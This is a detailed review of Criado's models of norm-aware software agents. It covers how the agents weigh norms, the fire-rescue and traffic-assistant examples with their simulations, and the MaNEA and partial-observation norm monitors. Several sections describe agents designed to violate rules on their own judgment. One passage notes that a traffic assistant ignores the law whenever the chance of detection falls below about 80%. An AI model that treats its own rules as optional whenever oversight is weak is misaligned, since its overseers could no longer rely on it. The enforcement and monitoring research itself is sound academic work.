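# Natalia Criado's models of norm compliance and norm enforcement in software agents

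## How does a norm enter an agent's reasoning, and why may the agent break it?

Natalia Criado is a computer scientist. Her entry in dblp, an online bibliography of computer science, listed her at the Universitat Politècnica de València in April 2024. She previously held posts at Bolton and Liverpool John Moores, and King's College London lists her among the leaders of research projects that ran until 2023. Since 2008 she has published on norms with a changing group of co-authors, at first mainly Estefania Argente, Vicente Botti and Pablo Noriega. In this work, norms are explicit rules that oblige, forbid or permit something, written so that a program can read and weigh them.

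The setting is the multi-agent system, a collection of programs that each pursue goals and interact with one another. In the early, closed systems, the agents shared an objective, and programmers could write the rules into the code. In an open system, people with different goals build the agents, the agents join and leave as they please, and no designer controls everyone's code. Criado, Argente and colleagues (2010), in *Towards a Normative BDI Architecture for Norm Compliance*, treat norms as the means of coordinating these agents. Their intended test case was m-Water, a simulated market in water rights, where government laws, the policies of basin managers and the customs of local users all apply at once.

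A designer could try to make violations impossible, for instance by having the platform block every forbidden action, but many researchers prefer rules that an agent can break. Winikoff, Dignum and colleagues (2026) explain why in *Engineering norm-aware BDI agents*. A rule that usually simplifies life will sometimes have consequences that somebody cannot accept. Their example is the people who went out during a complete Covid lockdown because they felt they had to see their families. Built-in rules also go out of date when circumstances change, and an agent that moves between societies meets others who follow different rules. A norm-autonomous agent, which stores norms explicitly and decides for itself whether to follow them, can cope with both problems. Since nobody can count on such an agent to obey, Criado has also designed architectures for enforcement.

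Criado's agents are belief-desire-intention (BDI) agents. Each agent stores data about how it takes the world to be (its beliefs), which states it prefers (its desires), and what it has committed itself to doing (its intentions). In each cycle, the agent updates its beliefs from sensors and messages, revises its desires, and picks a plan.

### Norms and instances

*Reasoning About Norms under Uncertainty in Dynamic Environments* (Criado, Argente and colleagues, 2014) gives the fullest account of how norms fit into that cycle. It represents a norm as a record with seven parts. Its running example is a fireman agent who leads victims out of a burning building and must give up when the rescue gets too dangerous.

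| Part | What it holds | In the rescue norm |
|---|---|---|
| Modality | Obligation or prohibition | Obligation |
| Condition | The action or state that the norm controls | Abort rescue R |
| Target | The role that the norm addresses | Fireman |
| Activation | When the norm starts to apply | R is risky |
| Expiry | When it stops applying | The fire in R is out |
| Sanction | The penalty for violation | None |
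| Reward | The benefit of compliance | None |

"Condition" is a slightly misleading term here, because it refers to what the agent must do or avoid, while the activation part specifies when the norm applies. The 2014 model has no permissions, because it treats everything as allowed unless a norm restricts it.

The letter R is a placeholder. When the fireman comes to believe that the rescue at a building called gateHouse is risky, it replaces R with gateHouse and creates an instance of the norm, which requires this fireman to abort the gateHouse rescue until the fire there is out. Only an instance binds a particular agent, so a norm can stay in memory indefinitely without applying to anyone. The agent decides separately whether to comply with each instance.

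### Earlier designs

Criado and colleagues classify earlier agent models by how they resolve conflicts between norms and goals. In NoA, from Martin Kollingbaum's 2005 thesis, and Normative KGP, by Sadri, Stathis and Toni (2006), the agent always follows the norm. This is sensible in a stable environment, but much less so where a norm can suddenly stop serving its purpose. BOID, which Broersen and colleagues introduced in 2001, lets goals compete with obligations, but it resolves every conflict by a fixed priority order programmed in advance, so an agent resolves the same conflict in the same way regardless of circumstances.

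López y López, Luck and d'Inverno (2006) came closest to what Criado wanted, with agents that consider present circumstances before deciding. But on Criado's reading, these agents are motivated only by sanctions and rewards, so an agent that knows of no enforcement has no reason to comply, and they need perfect knowledge of their surroundings. The rescue norm seems designed to expose both limits, because it carries no penalty and "risky" is a matter of degree.

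Criado and colleagues' work competes with EMIL, a project on agents that pick up norms by watching others, and their criticism of it softened over time. In 2010 they faulted EMIL for blind obedience. The 2014 paper describes the same agents as calculating expected outcomes with fixed utility functions.

### From a message to a desire

Criado's agents reason about norms using n-BDI, short for normative BDI. It extends an architecture by Casali, Godo and Sierra in which every belief, desire and intention carries a number from 0 to 1. The agent's memory is divided into contexts, and "bridge rules" carry conclusions from one context to another. The 2014 version adds one context for the norms in force and another for the norm instances that are currently active.

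The first version of the model appeared in 2010. Later that year, Criado and her co-authors criticized it for having a vague notion of a norm and treating norm recognition as a black box. Their revision scored a norm instance by averaging the certainty that the norm had started to apply, the certainty that it had not expired, and the standing of the norm itself. A norm that almost certainly does not apply could therefore still score about two thirds if the other two figures were high. The 2014 version multiplies its factors, so a single factor near zero makes the result low.

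**Acquiring the norm.** The fireman learns norms only from messages that state them. Three experts (they might be the instructor, the station boss and the brigade leader) report the abort norm and rate its salience, its importance to the society, at 0.75, 0.2 and 0.8. The agent trusts each expert according to how closely that expert agrees with the others:

reliability = 1 − average distance from the other ratings

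This gives reliabilities of 0.70, 0.425 and 0.675. The agent then takes the weighted average:

salience = (0.75 × 0.70 + 0.2 × 0.425 + 0.8 × 0.675) / (0.70 + 0.425 + 0.675) = 0.64

The plain mean would be 0.58, so the formula has moved the figure away from the dissenter's rating. It can discount dissent too heavily. An expert rates a norm 0 to signal that it no longer exists, but if the dissenter lowered its rating from 0.2 to 0, the salience the agent calculates would rise to 0.65, because the dissenter's reliability would fall faster than its rating.

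**Judging relevance.** The agent next asks how far the norm concerns it at this moment. It multiplies the salience by its certainty that the norm has become active (it believes the situation risky to degree 0.5) and by its certainty that it holds the target role (1, since it knows it is a fireman):

relevance = 0.64 × 0.5 × 1 = 0.32

If the agent later believes that the fire is out, it subtracts the certainty of that belief from the relevance, stopping at zero.

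To decide whether to comply with a norm, the agent lists the outcomes it expects from obeying and from violating it. It averages how much it wants the outcomes in each list, giving likelier ones more weight. Its willingness to comply is the average for obeying minus the average for violating. The lists include the obliged or forbidden act itself, any reward or sanction, and anything else the agent expects based on its beliefs. For simplicity, the model assumes perfect enforcement, so a sanction, where one exists, is certain. A 2013 model from the same team also takes emotions into account.

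The fireman neither wants nor objects to aborting in itself, so the act counts 0 both for and against. It estimates a 0.5 chance of surviving if it aborts and a 0.25 chance of saving another victim if it stays, and it wants both outcomes to degree 1.

- Obeying: (1 × 0 + 0.5 × 1) / (1 + 0.5) = 0.33
- Violating: (1 × 0 + 0.25 × 1) / (1 + 0.25) = 0.20
- Willingness: 0.33 − 0.20 = 0.13

In the worked example, the fireman agent's willingness to comply is 0.13, which exceeds the compliance threshold of 0.05. The agent therefore acquires a desire to abort, with a strength equal to relevance times willingness (0.32 × 0.13 = 0.04). It has a plan for leaving the building, so it drops its intention to continue and walks out. If the nearest victim is closer, so that the chance of saving someone rises to 0.5, the reasons for and against aborting balance. Willingness falls to 0, no new desire forms, and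 the agent breaks the norm by continuing.

In this last step, only willingness is compared with the threshold. Salience and relevance scale the resulting desire, so a trivial norm must meet the same threshold as a vital one. Criado and colleagues report that a desire of strength 0.04 displaces the fireman's intention to continue, which had the full strength of 1, but they do not show the calculation.

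### The fire-rescue experiment

To test the architecture, they simulated the rescue on square grids with sides of 3 to 10 cells. Victims stand at random positions, one cell burns at the start, and another catches fire at every step. The fireman dies once no path to the door remains. One comparison agent ignores the norm and keeps searching until it has rescued every reachable victim or died. Another, the "norm-constrained" fireman, treats the norm as a fixed rule and leaves when the share of burning cells around it passes a set limit.

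The team gave the n-BDI fireman one of three personalities. The empathetic fireman valued its own life and the victims' lives equally, the coward halved the value of the victims' lives, and the brave one halved the value of its own. The team first tuned both kinds of norm-following agent by trying each threshold value in 1,000 runs. The best risk limit was 0.31 and the best compliance threshold was 0.08. They then ran 1,000 simulations for every combination of grid size, door size and number of victims.

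| Fireman | Victims saved, % of achievable | Fireman survives, % | Success, % |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignores the norm | 99.96 | 22.49 | 22.48 |
| Fixed risk limit | 80.95 | 79.16 | 63.14 |
| n-BDI, empathetic | 87.83 | 76.80 | 66.76 |
| n-BDI, coward | 84.22 | 79.80 | 66.17 |
| n-BDI, brave | 99.87 | 36.46 | 36.41 |

Success is the product of the other two measures, though the published scores differ slightly from what the columns give when multiplied. The empathetic fireman scores 3.6 percentage points higher than the fixed-limit agent, a small gap but larger than the margins of error (0.62 and 1.14 points). The coward is perhaps more informative, because it survives about as often as the fixed-limit agent and saves more people. The formula also explains why the empathetic agent never aborts while carrying a victim. A fireman carrying a victim counts the chance of saving that victim as 1,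 which puts the violating side at 0.5, and the empathetic agent's obeying side can never exceed 0.5.

The results support the claim that weighing consequences works better than a rigid cut-off, but it is hard to say how much of the gain comes from reasoning about norms. The fixed-limit agent looks only at the neighbouring cells, while the n-BDI agent also uses its distances to the door and the victims. A program with no concept of a norm could use those distances just as well.

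The simulation left much of the architecture untested. It had one agent and one norm, with no sanction, and salience stayed at 0.64 throughout, so the mechanism for combining expert opinions played no part in the results. The researchers also did not implement BOID or any of the other designs they criticise. They attribute the small gain to having a single fireman and expect a larger gain with teams, which they did not simulate.

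### When norms conflict

The fireman never has to choose between norms. Criado, Black and Luck (2016) address that choice in *A Coherence Maximisation Process For Solving Normative Inconsistencies*, using the philosopher Paul Thagard's model of reasoning as a search for the set of elements that fit together best. The agent draws a graph of its active norm instances, the norms they come from, and the beliefs and desires that bear on them. Positive links join elements that support each other, and negative links join elements that clash. The agent then scores every possible selection of instances. A selection gains points for each positive link if it accepts both elements, and for each negative link if it accepts one element and rejects the other. Only instances can be rejected, so an agent with four instances has 15 selections to compare.

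In the paper's example, a program assigns university web pages to a fast or a slow server. Maintenance on the slow server creates an obligation to use the fast one (salience 1), and a permission for academics also supports using it (0.3). A general ban on the fast server (0.6) and a ban on both servers during a security threat (0.8) conflict with these norms. An agent that ranked norms by salience would follow the obligation. The coherence method instead picks the two bans, which score 5.57 against 5.43 for the other pair. Each pair gets the same 5 points for its internal agreement and its clashes with the other pair. The margin therefore comes from the links to the underlying norms, where two fairly important norms together count for more than a very important one and a weak one.

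The number attached to an instance here now measures how easily the agent can comply. In one test, this number and the salience were drawn at random for a ban and a permission that contradicted each other. In 22.84% of runs, the coherence method chose an instance that the agent could not fulfil, compared with 49.24% for a fixed salience order and 37.52% for a rule that averaged salience and ease.

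That comparison makes the coherence method look better than it is, because the method left roughly a quarter of the conflicts unresolved and these could not count as failures. Its failure rate among the conflicts it did resolve works out to about 30%. This is still well below the rate for the fixed order, but close to the 32.54% for always picking the easier instance. Criado and colleagues regard the abstentions as a strength, because an undecided agent can wait, delegate the task or propose a change to the norms. The agent can do this only if it has time. In larger random sets of up to 20 instances, the method resolved nearly every inconsistency, but Criado and colleagues did not check whether those resolutions were good.

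### Design problems that remain

Getting a norm into an ordinary BDI program was still an open engineering problem in 2026. Winikoff and colleagues use the example of a commuter who needs a train ticket to describe three things an agent should be able to do. It should be able to add the purchase to its journey, ride without a ticket knowing that a fine is likely, or take the car because the norm adds to the cost of the train. None of the seven earlier lines of work they compare supports adding a step such as the ticket purchase, and only one runs on unmodified BDI software.

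Their comparison leaves out Criado's n-BDI (the NBDI it includes is another team's system). By the same standard, n-BDI handles deliberate violation well. It is vaguer about the added step. It turns the norm into another desire and passes that to the planner, but the 2014 paper doesn't show how the agent would fit buying a ticket into a different plan at the right moment.

The 2026 method converts each norm into a small tree of plans, with separate branches for violating the norm, conforming to it and cases where it does not apply. In the paper's example, the programmer attaches the tree to the existing plan at the point where the agent can still buy a ticket. Each branch carries labels such as cost, speed or loss of reputation, and the agent compares them by its own preferences without combining them into a single willingness score. The ticket costs 1 and the expected fine is 1.5. An agent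 that values public spending counts the ticket as 0.5 and buys it, while one that resents such spending counts it as 2 and rides without a ticket.

The method still has gaps. Common BDI platforms do not look ahead, so they struggle with a ban on a state, such as being on the train without a ticket. The programmer has to replace it with a ban on an action, such as boarding, and Winikoff and colleagues concede that the two are not equivalent. Programmers must also find the attachment points by hand. A norm that arrives while the agent is running would require new plans, which the method cannot yet provide, whereas n-BDI can at least take in such a norm through messages from experts. Winikoff and colleagues have demonstrated their approach only on small commuting scenarios and leave the question of how much computation it needs in a large system for future work.

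## How does the agent weigh goals, sanctions and emotions before obeying?

The fireman in the 2014 experiment weighs only the outcomes it expects, but in a decision rule the team published a year earlier, the agent also anticipates shame. In *Human-inspired model for norm compliance decision making*, Criado, Argente and colleagues (2013) wanted people to be able to delegate tasks that laws and social norms regulate. Users would stop delegating to an agent whose choices about those norms made no sense to them, and they might be legally liable for what it did. The agent should therefore decide about norms much as its user would.

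The team took three motives for compliance from the social theorist Jon Elster's *Social Norms and Economic Theory* (1989): people's own goals, the rewards and punishments they expect from others, and emotions such as shame and fear. They first outlined the model in an extended abstract, *Determining the Willingness to Comply With Norms* (Criado, Argente and colleagues, 2012), and Criado's doctoral thesis, *Using Norms To Control Open Multi-Agent Systems* (2012), has a chapter on it. The formulas below are from the 2013 article. Anyone implementing the model should check them against the one-page correction that followed, *Corrigendum to 'Human-inspired model for norm compliance decision making'* (Criado, Argente and colleagues, 2014).

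### The traffic assistant

The running example is an assistant that plans driving routes and recommends a speed for each stretch. One norm obliges drivers to slow down in any area with heavy rain, or pay a fine. Sometimes no lawful route meets all the user's requirements, and the user may want to break a rule to arrive sooner. Asking the user to rate every norm would defeat the purpose of delegating the planning.

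This user has a fast new car and likes to show it off. Area a1 is crowded, so the user's wish not to slow down there has a strength of 0.9. Fines in a1 are low, and the wish to avoid one has a strength of only 0.25. The wish to avoid an accident has a strength of 1. A weather server gives a 75% chance of heavy rain in a1, so the relevance of the instance is 0.75. The traffic authority gives the norm its highest priority, so the norm's salience is 1.

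### The three factors

The agent scores each motive from -1 to 1 and takes a weighted average:

willingness = (w1 × self-interest + w2 × expectation + w3 × emotion) / (w1 + w2 + w3)

The weights range from 0 to 1 and are the same for every norm. Criado and colleagues call them the agent's personality, and in the example the user sets all three equal.

**Self-interest** is the desirability of performing the act an obligation requires or avoiding the act a prohibition forbids.

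desirability = average strength of the desires it favours − average strength of the desires it hinders

Slowing down favours none of the user's desires and hinders one, so self-interest is 0 − 0.9 = -0.9.

**Expectation** covers official rewards and sanctions. Let r be the desirability of the reward and s the desirability of avoiding the sanction.

- If neither is negative: r + s − (r × s)
- If both are negative: r + s + (r × s)
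- Otherwise: r + s

The rule comes from MYCIN, an early medical expert system that used it to combine evidence. Two reasons pointing the same way reinforce each other, but the total stays between -1 and 1. The rain norm offers no reward, so expectation is 0 + 0.25 − 0 = 0.25.

**Emotion** combines two reactions that the agent predicts if it breaks the norm. Shame equals the salience of the norm, or of the most salient one if several norms cover the case. It can only favour obedience. The other reaction is fear or hope about what would follow:

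fear = −(sum of probability × desirability for each consequence) / (sum of the probabilities)

A negative fear value means hope, and counts in favour of breaking the norm. If fear is positive, the agent combines it with shame using the MYCIN rule, shame + fear − (shame × fear). Otherwise it adds the two. The assistant believes that not slowing down has a 25% chance of causing an accident, which has a desirability of −1. Fear is therefore −(0.25 × −1) / 0.25 = 1. Shame is also 1, so emotion is 1 + 1 − (1 × 1) = 1.

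The assistant only calculates which emotions would affect the decision, using a psychological theory by Ortony, Clore and Collins that explains emotions as evaluations of events and actions. Criado and colleagues stress that they were not trying to build emotional agents. Argente later worked on agents that do model emotion. *Introducing norms in the reasoning cycle of emotional aware Jason agents* (Pérez, Argente and colleagues, 2022) adds norms to agents of that kind, written in the BDI programming language Jason.

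The example does not quite fit Elster's theory. Elster separates legal norms, which paid specialists enforce, from social norms, which ordinary community members enforce. The model keeps this division by counting fines under expectation and disapproval under emotion. But in the example, the shame score comes from a traffic authority's priority rating, and a rule can rank high in the highway code without other drivers caring much about it.

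### Obey, ignore or violate

With equal weights, willingness is (-0.9 + 0.25 + 1) / 3 = 0.12. The agent compares this with its compliance threshold, which is 0.1 in the example.

| Willingness | Decision | New desire |
|---|---|---|
| Above 0.1 | Obey | To do what the norm demands |
| From -0.1 to 0.1 | Ignore | None |
| Below -0.1 | Violate | To do the opposite |

An agent deliberately violates a norm when it expects breaking the norm to do some good. The paper's example is a pregnant driver who doesn't wear a seat belt because she believes this is safer for the baby. Ignoring the rain norm would break it too, because the car would keep its speed. The fireman who carries on also breaks a norm by ignoring it.

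Here 0.12 is above the threshold, so the assistant decides to obey and forms a desire to slow down. An "internalisation function" sets the strength of that desire:

strength = (relevance × willingness) / (1 − relevance − willingness + 2 × relevance × willingness)

This gives 0.09 / 0.31 = 0.29. The plain multiplication in the 2014 model would give 0.09.

The assistant now has a desire of 0.29 to slow down and one of 0.9 not to. Criado and colleagues leave this conflict to a later revision step, citing the architecture by Casali, Godo and Sierra. If that step kept the stronger desire, the car would not slow down. The example therefore shows an agent deciding to comply, but not whether it actually complies. The user's taste for speed also counts twice, since it first lowers the agent's willingness to comply and then conflicts with the resulting desire to slow down.

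### Changing the numbers

The following calculations are not in the paper. They use other values in its formulas to show how much the decision depends on each one.

Like the 2014 version, this model assumes perfect enforcement, though Criado and colleagues add that an agent that knows the chance of being caught should weight the fine by it. If that chance is p, willingness becomes (-0.9 + 0.25p + 1) / 3, which exceeds 0.1 only when p is above 80%. Below that, the assistant ignores the norm. Real monitors miss violations, so an agent that obeys under the paper's assumption could easily stop obeying in practice. If the user minded the fine at strength 1 instead of 0.25, the required chance would fall to 20%.

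**Fear of unlikely events.** The fear formula divides by the total probability, so when the agent predicts only one consequence, the probability cancels out. A 1% risk of an accident then frightens the assistant as much as a 25% risk. The original example hides this, because a salience of 1 already puts emotion at its maximum. With a salience of 0.2, the difference shows:

| Accident risk | Willingness, formula as printed | Willingness without the division |
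|---|---|---|
| 25% | 0.12 (obey) | -0.08 (ignore) |
| 1% | 0.12 (obey) | -0.15 (violate) |

When there are several consequences, only their relative probabilities matter. The 2014 formula also divides by total probability, but it largely avoids this problem because its list of outcomes always includes the act itself, with a probability of 1.

Because the model averages the strengths of the hindered desires, an extra reason to drive fast can make the assistant more willing to slow down. Suppose the user also has a faint wish, of strength 0.1, to overtake a bus in a1, which slowing down would hinder. The average falls from 0.9 to 0.5, so self-interest rises to -0.5 and willingness to slow down rises to 0.25. Adding up the desires, with a cap, would avoid this.

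If the weather server reported a 95% chance of rain, the new desire would have a strength of 0.72 instead of 0.29. At 100%, when the norm is certain to be relevant, the formula gives the maximum strength of 1 for any willingness above the threshold. Even an agent barely willing to comply would then want to slow down strongly enough to outweigh the 0.9 against it.

### The simulations

Criado and colleagues tested seven agent types, one for each way of switching the three weights on or off, leaving out the agent with no motives. In each of 1,000 runs, a program created one agent of each type and gave all seven the same beliefs, desires and norms.

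The first set of runs used random material. There were 100 possible states of the world, up to 10 norms with up to 10 instances each, 10 strong goals, and up to 100 beliefs about what causes what. The second set used the rain norm alone, in one of 10 areas, with random values for its salience and for the risk of an accident. Crowding, fines and traffic varied between areas. The published charts show the percentages, and the text gives these comparisons:

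| Agent type | Random norms | Rain norm |
|---|---|---|
| Egoist (self-interest only) | Ignores more than the other two single-motive types | Mostly violates, never obeys |
| Cautious (expectation only) | Ignores fewer than the egoist | Mostly obeys, never violates |
| Emotional (emotion only) | Obeys most and ignores fewest of the single-motive types | Obeys almost always, never violates |
| Egoist–cautious | Ignores more than the cautious type | Mixed |
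| Egoist–emotional | Tends to obey | Mixed |
| Cautious–emotional | Tends to obey | Obeys most of all |
| All three | Tends to obey, but less than the other types with emotion | Mixed |

With random norms, egoist and cautious agents chose to obey about as often as they chose to violate. This is expected by chance, since a random norm is as likely to help a goal as to hinder it, and a random sanction may be something the agent wants. Cautious agents were more prone to comply than egoists, as described in the 2012 abstract, but they also deliberately violated more norms because they ignored fewer.

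The team then varied the settings one at a time. Raising the salience of the norms increased obedience only in agents with an emotion weight, and purely emotional agents obeyed nearly every norm. Cutting the number of goals from 10 to 3 made egoists ignore most norms, because few norms affected their goals. When agents knew very little about cause and effect, those with emotions obeyed more, because they had few hopes or fears to weigh against shame. Based on these results, Criado and colleagues advise against using egoist agents where goals are few, and purely emotional ones where every norm is highly salient or little is known about consequences.

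Raising the compliance threshold from 0.1 to 0.2 made all types of agent ignore more norms, especially the mixed ones. Averaging independent random scores pulls the result toward zero, which is a more likely reason than the paper's explanation that a mixed agent obeys only if every factor is above the threshold. That explanation can't be right, because the traffic assistant obeys with a self-interest score of -0.9.

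The rain results follow even more directly from the set-up. The user never wants to slow down, so an egoist's willingness can't be positive. The user also never wants a fine or an accident, so the willingness of cautious and emotional agents can't be negative. The paper describes these two types as norm-abiding, although a cautious assistant in an area with low fines ignores the norm and keeps its speed in heavy rain, which the norm forbids.

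The results also don't match the fear formula. Criado and colleagues say that emotional assistants ignored the norm only when its salience was low, traffic was light and an accident was unlikely. But each area had only one predicted consequence, so under the printed formula the likelihood of an accident should have made no difference. Either the program used a different formula or their explanation is partly wrong.

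In the simulations, changing the weights changed the agents' behaviour in predictable ways, which a user would need when choosing an agent's personality. Because no people took part, the simulations can't show whether any of these agents decides as its user would. Criado and colleagues left that test for future work.

### How people treat a rule with no penalty

More recent experiments give some idea of which motives a human-like agent would need. For *Why people follow rules*, Gächter, Molleman and Nosenzo (2025) tested 14,034 people, most of them American workers on the online platform Amazon Mechanical Turk. Their CRISP framework explains rule-following by intrinsic respect for rules, extrinsic incentives, social expectations and social preferences (concern for how one's conduct affects others).

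In the basic task, participants moved a circle to a red traffic light and then to a finishing line. They started with 20 money units, worth a dollar in all, and lost one every second. They were told that the rule was to wait for green, which took 12 seconds, but also that they would earn more by moving on at once. Waiting cost them about half of what they could have earned. Participants were alone and anonymous, and nobody punished violations or suffered from them. Even so, 70.0% waited. Among participants who first had to answer questions about the payoffs, 57.8% waited.

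An agent in the 2013 model would have little reason to wait. Its self-interest is negative, its expectation is 0, and it has no consequences to fear, so only shame can favour the rule. If losing half the money counts as -0.5, an agent with equal weights and a threshold of 0.1 waits only when salience is above 0.8. Without shame, the model would predict that nobody waits, so the experiment supports Criado's decision to look beyond sanctions and rewards. Gächter and colleagues also found that people prone to shame were more likely to follow the rule, though this is only a correlation.

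In a second series, participants said what they would do if different shares of other people disapproved of breaking the rule. Conformity rose from 35.2% when at most a fifth disapproved to 56.0% when more than four fifths did. Of the participants, 30% began to follow the rule once disapproval reached a certain level, 29% never followed it, 19% always did, and the rest showed no steady pattern. The first group behaves much like an agent that weighs self-interest against shame, and those who never followed the rule resemble egoists.

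The 19% are harder to explain with the model. Salience measures what society thinks of a norm, so the model could reproduce their behaviour only with agents that care solely about emotion and react to the slightest disapproval. Gächter and colleagues see them as evidence of respect for the rule itself, which is not one of Criado's three factors. The model also has no input for how many others obey, yet conformity rose from 28.5% to 56% as the share of others said to be following the rule went from the lowest fifth to the highest.

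A final series added motives one by one, with different participants in each condition. All of them answered the payoff questions first.

| Condition | Followed the rule |
|---|---|
| No consequences | 55% |
| Breaking the rule cancels a $1 donation to the Red Cross | 61% |
| The same, plus a 10% chance of losing all earnings | 62% |
| The same, but with a 90% chance | 78% |

The model could represent the lost donation as a feared consequence if the user cares about the charity. The last two rows are a problem because the model assumes perfect enforcement, so it treats a 10% chance of punishment the same as a 90% chance. Weighting the sanction by its probability, which Criado and colleagues suggested but did not build in, would at least distinguish the two cases.

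The traffic-light rule was arbitrary, it mainly required patience, and an experimenter had set it, so the percentages may not apply to speed limits or office rules. The experiments also can't test Criado's weighted average as an account of how an individual trades one motive against another, because each person in the final series faced only one condition.

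## How are norms enforced in an open system, and how do new ones arise?

A platform can block forbidden actions, which researchers call regimentation, or it can let agents break the rules and then detect and sanction violations, which they call enforcement.

*Norm enforceability in Electronic Institutions* (Criado, Argente and colleagues, 2010) describes a case in which neither blocking violations nor punishing them works. An electronic institution is a software counterpart of an auction house or a registry office, where agents take on roles and interact only through messages. AMELI, the program that runs such institutions, uses "governors" that let permitted messages through and block the rest. But a governor cannot control what agents do outside the institution, and an ordinary enforcement system cannot punish violations it does not detect.

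The example comes from m-Water, the simulated market in water rights. The government requires the parties to register every transfer within fifteen days and wait for approval, but a local rule leaves it to them to start the registration. User A sells a right to user B, and neither registers the sale. A then sells the same right to user C for an overlapping period, and C registers and gets approval. The violation becomes apparent only when C tries to draw water and finds none, because B is already taking it.

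The team's solution is a grievance procedure in which C can negotiate with B, with or without a mediator, or take the case to a jury whose decision is binding. In the example, the jury sanctions both A and B for failing to register the first sale and finds that A sold the same right twice. Criado and colleagues note that such double sales happen in Spain, where nobody can monitor every negotiation.

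A procedure like this catches only violations that hurt someone who is willing to complain. If there had been enough water for both buyers, the double sale might never have been discovered. The procedure also rules out anonymous agents, because the jury has to summon the parties. The team conceded that the procedure still lacked the arbitration, trust and argumentation methods that would make it reliable.

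### MaNEA

The same group automated the whole process for acts that a platform can observe. *A Distributed Architecture for Enforcing Norms in Open MAS* (Criado, Argente and colleagues, 2012), first presented at a 2011 workshop, describes an enforcement system built into the agent platform Magentix. A longer journal article, *MaNEA* (Criado Pacheco, Argente Villaplana and colleagues, 2013), followed with the system's name in its title.

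Four components share the work of enforcing norms. The Organization Management System registers norms and records which agent plays which role. The Trace Manager sends each subscriber only the types of event it has requested. The Norm Manager tracks norms and their instances, and the Norm Enforcer tracks individual agents.

Criado's doctoral thesis, published under her full surname, Criado Pacheco, follows one norm through the system. The norm requires two robots on an assembly line to report their performance on a task whenever the supervisor audits it.

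1. The Organization Management System announces the norm. The Norm Manager stores it and subscribes to the event "audit starts".
2. The supervisor starts an audit of the assembling task. The Norm Manager creates an instance, subscribes to the event that will end it, and notifies the Norm Enforcer.
3. The Norm Enforcer opens a record for each robot and subscribes to their performance reports.
4. Robot r2 reports a performance of 0.45. The Norm Enforcer announces a reward and closes r2's record. Robot r1 reports only its costs, which do not satisfy the norm.
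5. The supervisor ends the audit. The record for r1 is still open, so the Norm Enforcer announces a sanction.

This norm specifies no penalty, so the only consequence r1 faces is publicity. That may still harm r1, since other agents can use the announcements to choose their partners.

For a prohibition, the Norm Enforcer sanctions the agent if the forbidden event occurs and rewards it if the instance expires first. It immediately sanctions an agent that quits its role before meeting an obligation, so agents can't avoid sanctions by quitting. If someone deletes a norm, its open records lapse and nobody is punished.

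Agents that cannot reason about norms can also take part, because the platform checks for violations and punishes partners who cheat them. But their programmers still have to write the norms into their code if the agents are to avoid sanctions themselves.

The system can spread its work across multiple Norm Managers and Norm Enforcers. When a Norm Manager's inbox is about to fill up, the manager copies itself, and the copy handles new norms. A manager with no norms left deletes itself, unless it is the last one accepting new norms. Norm Enforcers can divide the agents by role or by group. Criado and colleagues call this a preliminary solution, and the workshop paper reports no experiments.

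The thesis evaluates MaNEA by counting messages. It compares the system with a centralised design by Cardoso and Oliveira and a two-layer design by Modgil and colleagues. In both of these, agents report everything they do, so 100 agents acting over 100 steps generate 10,000 reports before anyone breaks a norm. MaNEA needs no such reports, but it pays for each norm that comes into force:

messages per activation = 3 + number of agents in the target role

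Further messages follow when an agent fulfils or violates the norm and when the instance expires. MaNEA therefore adds little overhead when norms govern only a small part of what agents do.

The simulations support this. In the standard setting, with 100 agents, 10 roles, 20 norms and 100 types of action, of which 60 could trigger, end, fulfil or violate a norm, MaNEA needed fewer messages than either rival. Its advantage grew with the number of unregulated actions. With fewer than 60 types of action, every action was relevant to a norm, and MaNEA did worse than both. Criado Pacheco concludes that in a heavily regulated system it would be better to have agents report everything or to block violations outright.

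Message counts say little about whether enforcement works. The simulated agents chose their actions at random, so no sanction could have changed their behaviour.

### Reconstructing what the monitor missed

MaNEA also relies on the platform to produce an event for every relevant act. Observing every act is often too expensive, which is why traffic authorities put speed cameras only in selected places. *Norm Monitoring under Partial Action Observability* (Criado and Jose Such, 2015) describes a norm monitor that can infer some of the actions it did not observe.

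Their example has three robots and six offices, a to f. A norm forbids a robot from entering an office that another robot occupies at the start of the step. Cameras cover only the corridors joining office b to offices a, c and f.

| Robot | Start | First move | Second move |
|---|---|---|---|
| r1 | a | to b (seen) | to c (seen) |
| r2 | d | to a (unseen) | to e (unseen) |
| r3 | e | to a (unseen) | to b (seen) |

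In the first step, r2 and r3 both break the norm by entering office a, where r1 started. An ordinary monitor detects only r1's lawful move, so it reports no violations.

The second step reveals r3's violation. A camera records r3 leaving a, so it must have been in a after the first step. Since it started in e, it must have moved from e to a, which was occupied. Criado and Such call this an identified violation because the monitor has determined exactly what r3 did.

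The evidence against r2 is less direct. From d it could move only to a or e, and both were occupied, so either move broke the norm. This is a discovered violation, meaning the monitor can tell that r2 broke the norm without knowing which move it made.

The paper offers two ways of doing this. Full reconstruction lists every consistent combination of moves by all the unseen robots and keeps the moves that appear in every combination. In this example, it identifies r3's move but not r2's, which differs between the two possible combinations. Approximate reconstruction lists each robot's options separately and also checks whether all of that robot's options are forbidden, so it catches both robots. Full reconstruction misses r2 only because it lacks this check, which could presumably be added.

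The bigger difference is in the amount of computation. If 20 unseen robots have three options each, there are about 3.5 billion combinations but only 60 separate options. In the worst case, the work for approximate reconstruction grows with the square of the number of agents, multiplied by the number of possible actions. The work for full reconstruction grows exponentially, so the researchers could test it only on small cases.

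They simulated buildings with up to 500 offices and 250 robots. The table gives the share of violations detected:

| Corridors with cameras | Ordinary monitor | Approximate: identified | Approximate: discovered | Approximate: total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 11% | 14% | 9% | 23% |
| 40% | 31% | 40% | 12% | 52% |
| 60% | 55% | 71% | 10% | 81% |
| 80% | 78% | 91% | 4% | 95% |

Criado and Such report an average improvement of 39% relative to the ordinary monitor's score, not 39 percentage points. This could still change behaviour. The traffic assistant described earlier obeys only if its chance of a fine is above 80%, and with cameras in 60% of corridors, reconstruction raises detection from 55% to just over 80%.

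In small buildings, the two methods performed almost equally well. With cameras in 40% of corridors, full reconstruction found 68% of violations and the approximate method found 72%, while the ordinary monitor found 32%.

The method depends on agents having few options. In large buildings with the minimum number of corridors, the approximate monitor caught 98% of violations and the ordinary one 51%. When the researchers added a fifth of the remaining possible corridors, the approximate monitor caught 61% and the ordinary one 48%. The inference about r2 also assumes that every robot moves at every step; if r2 could have waited in d, the monitor could not have concluded anything.

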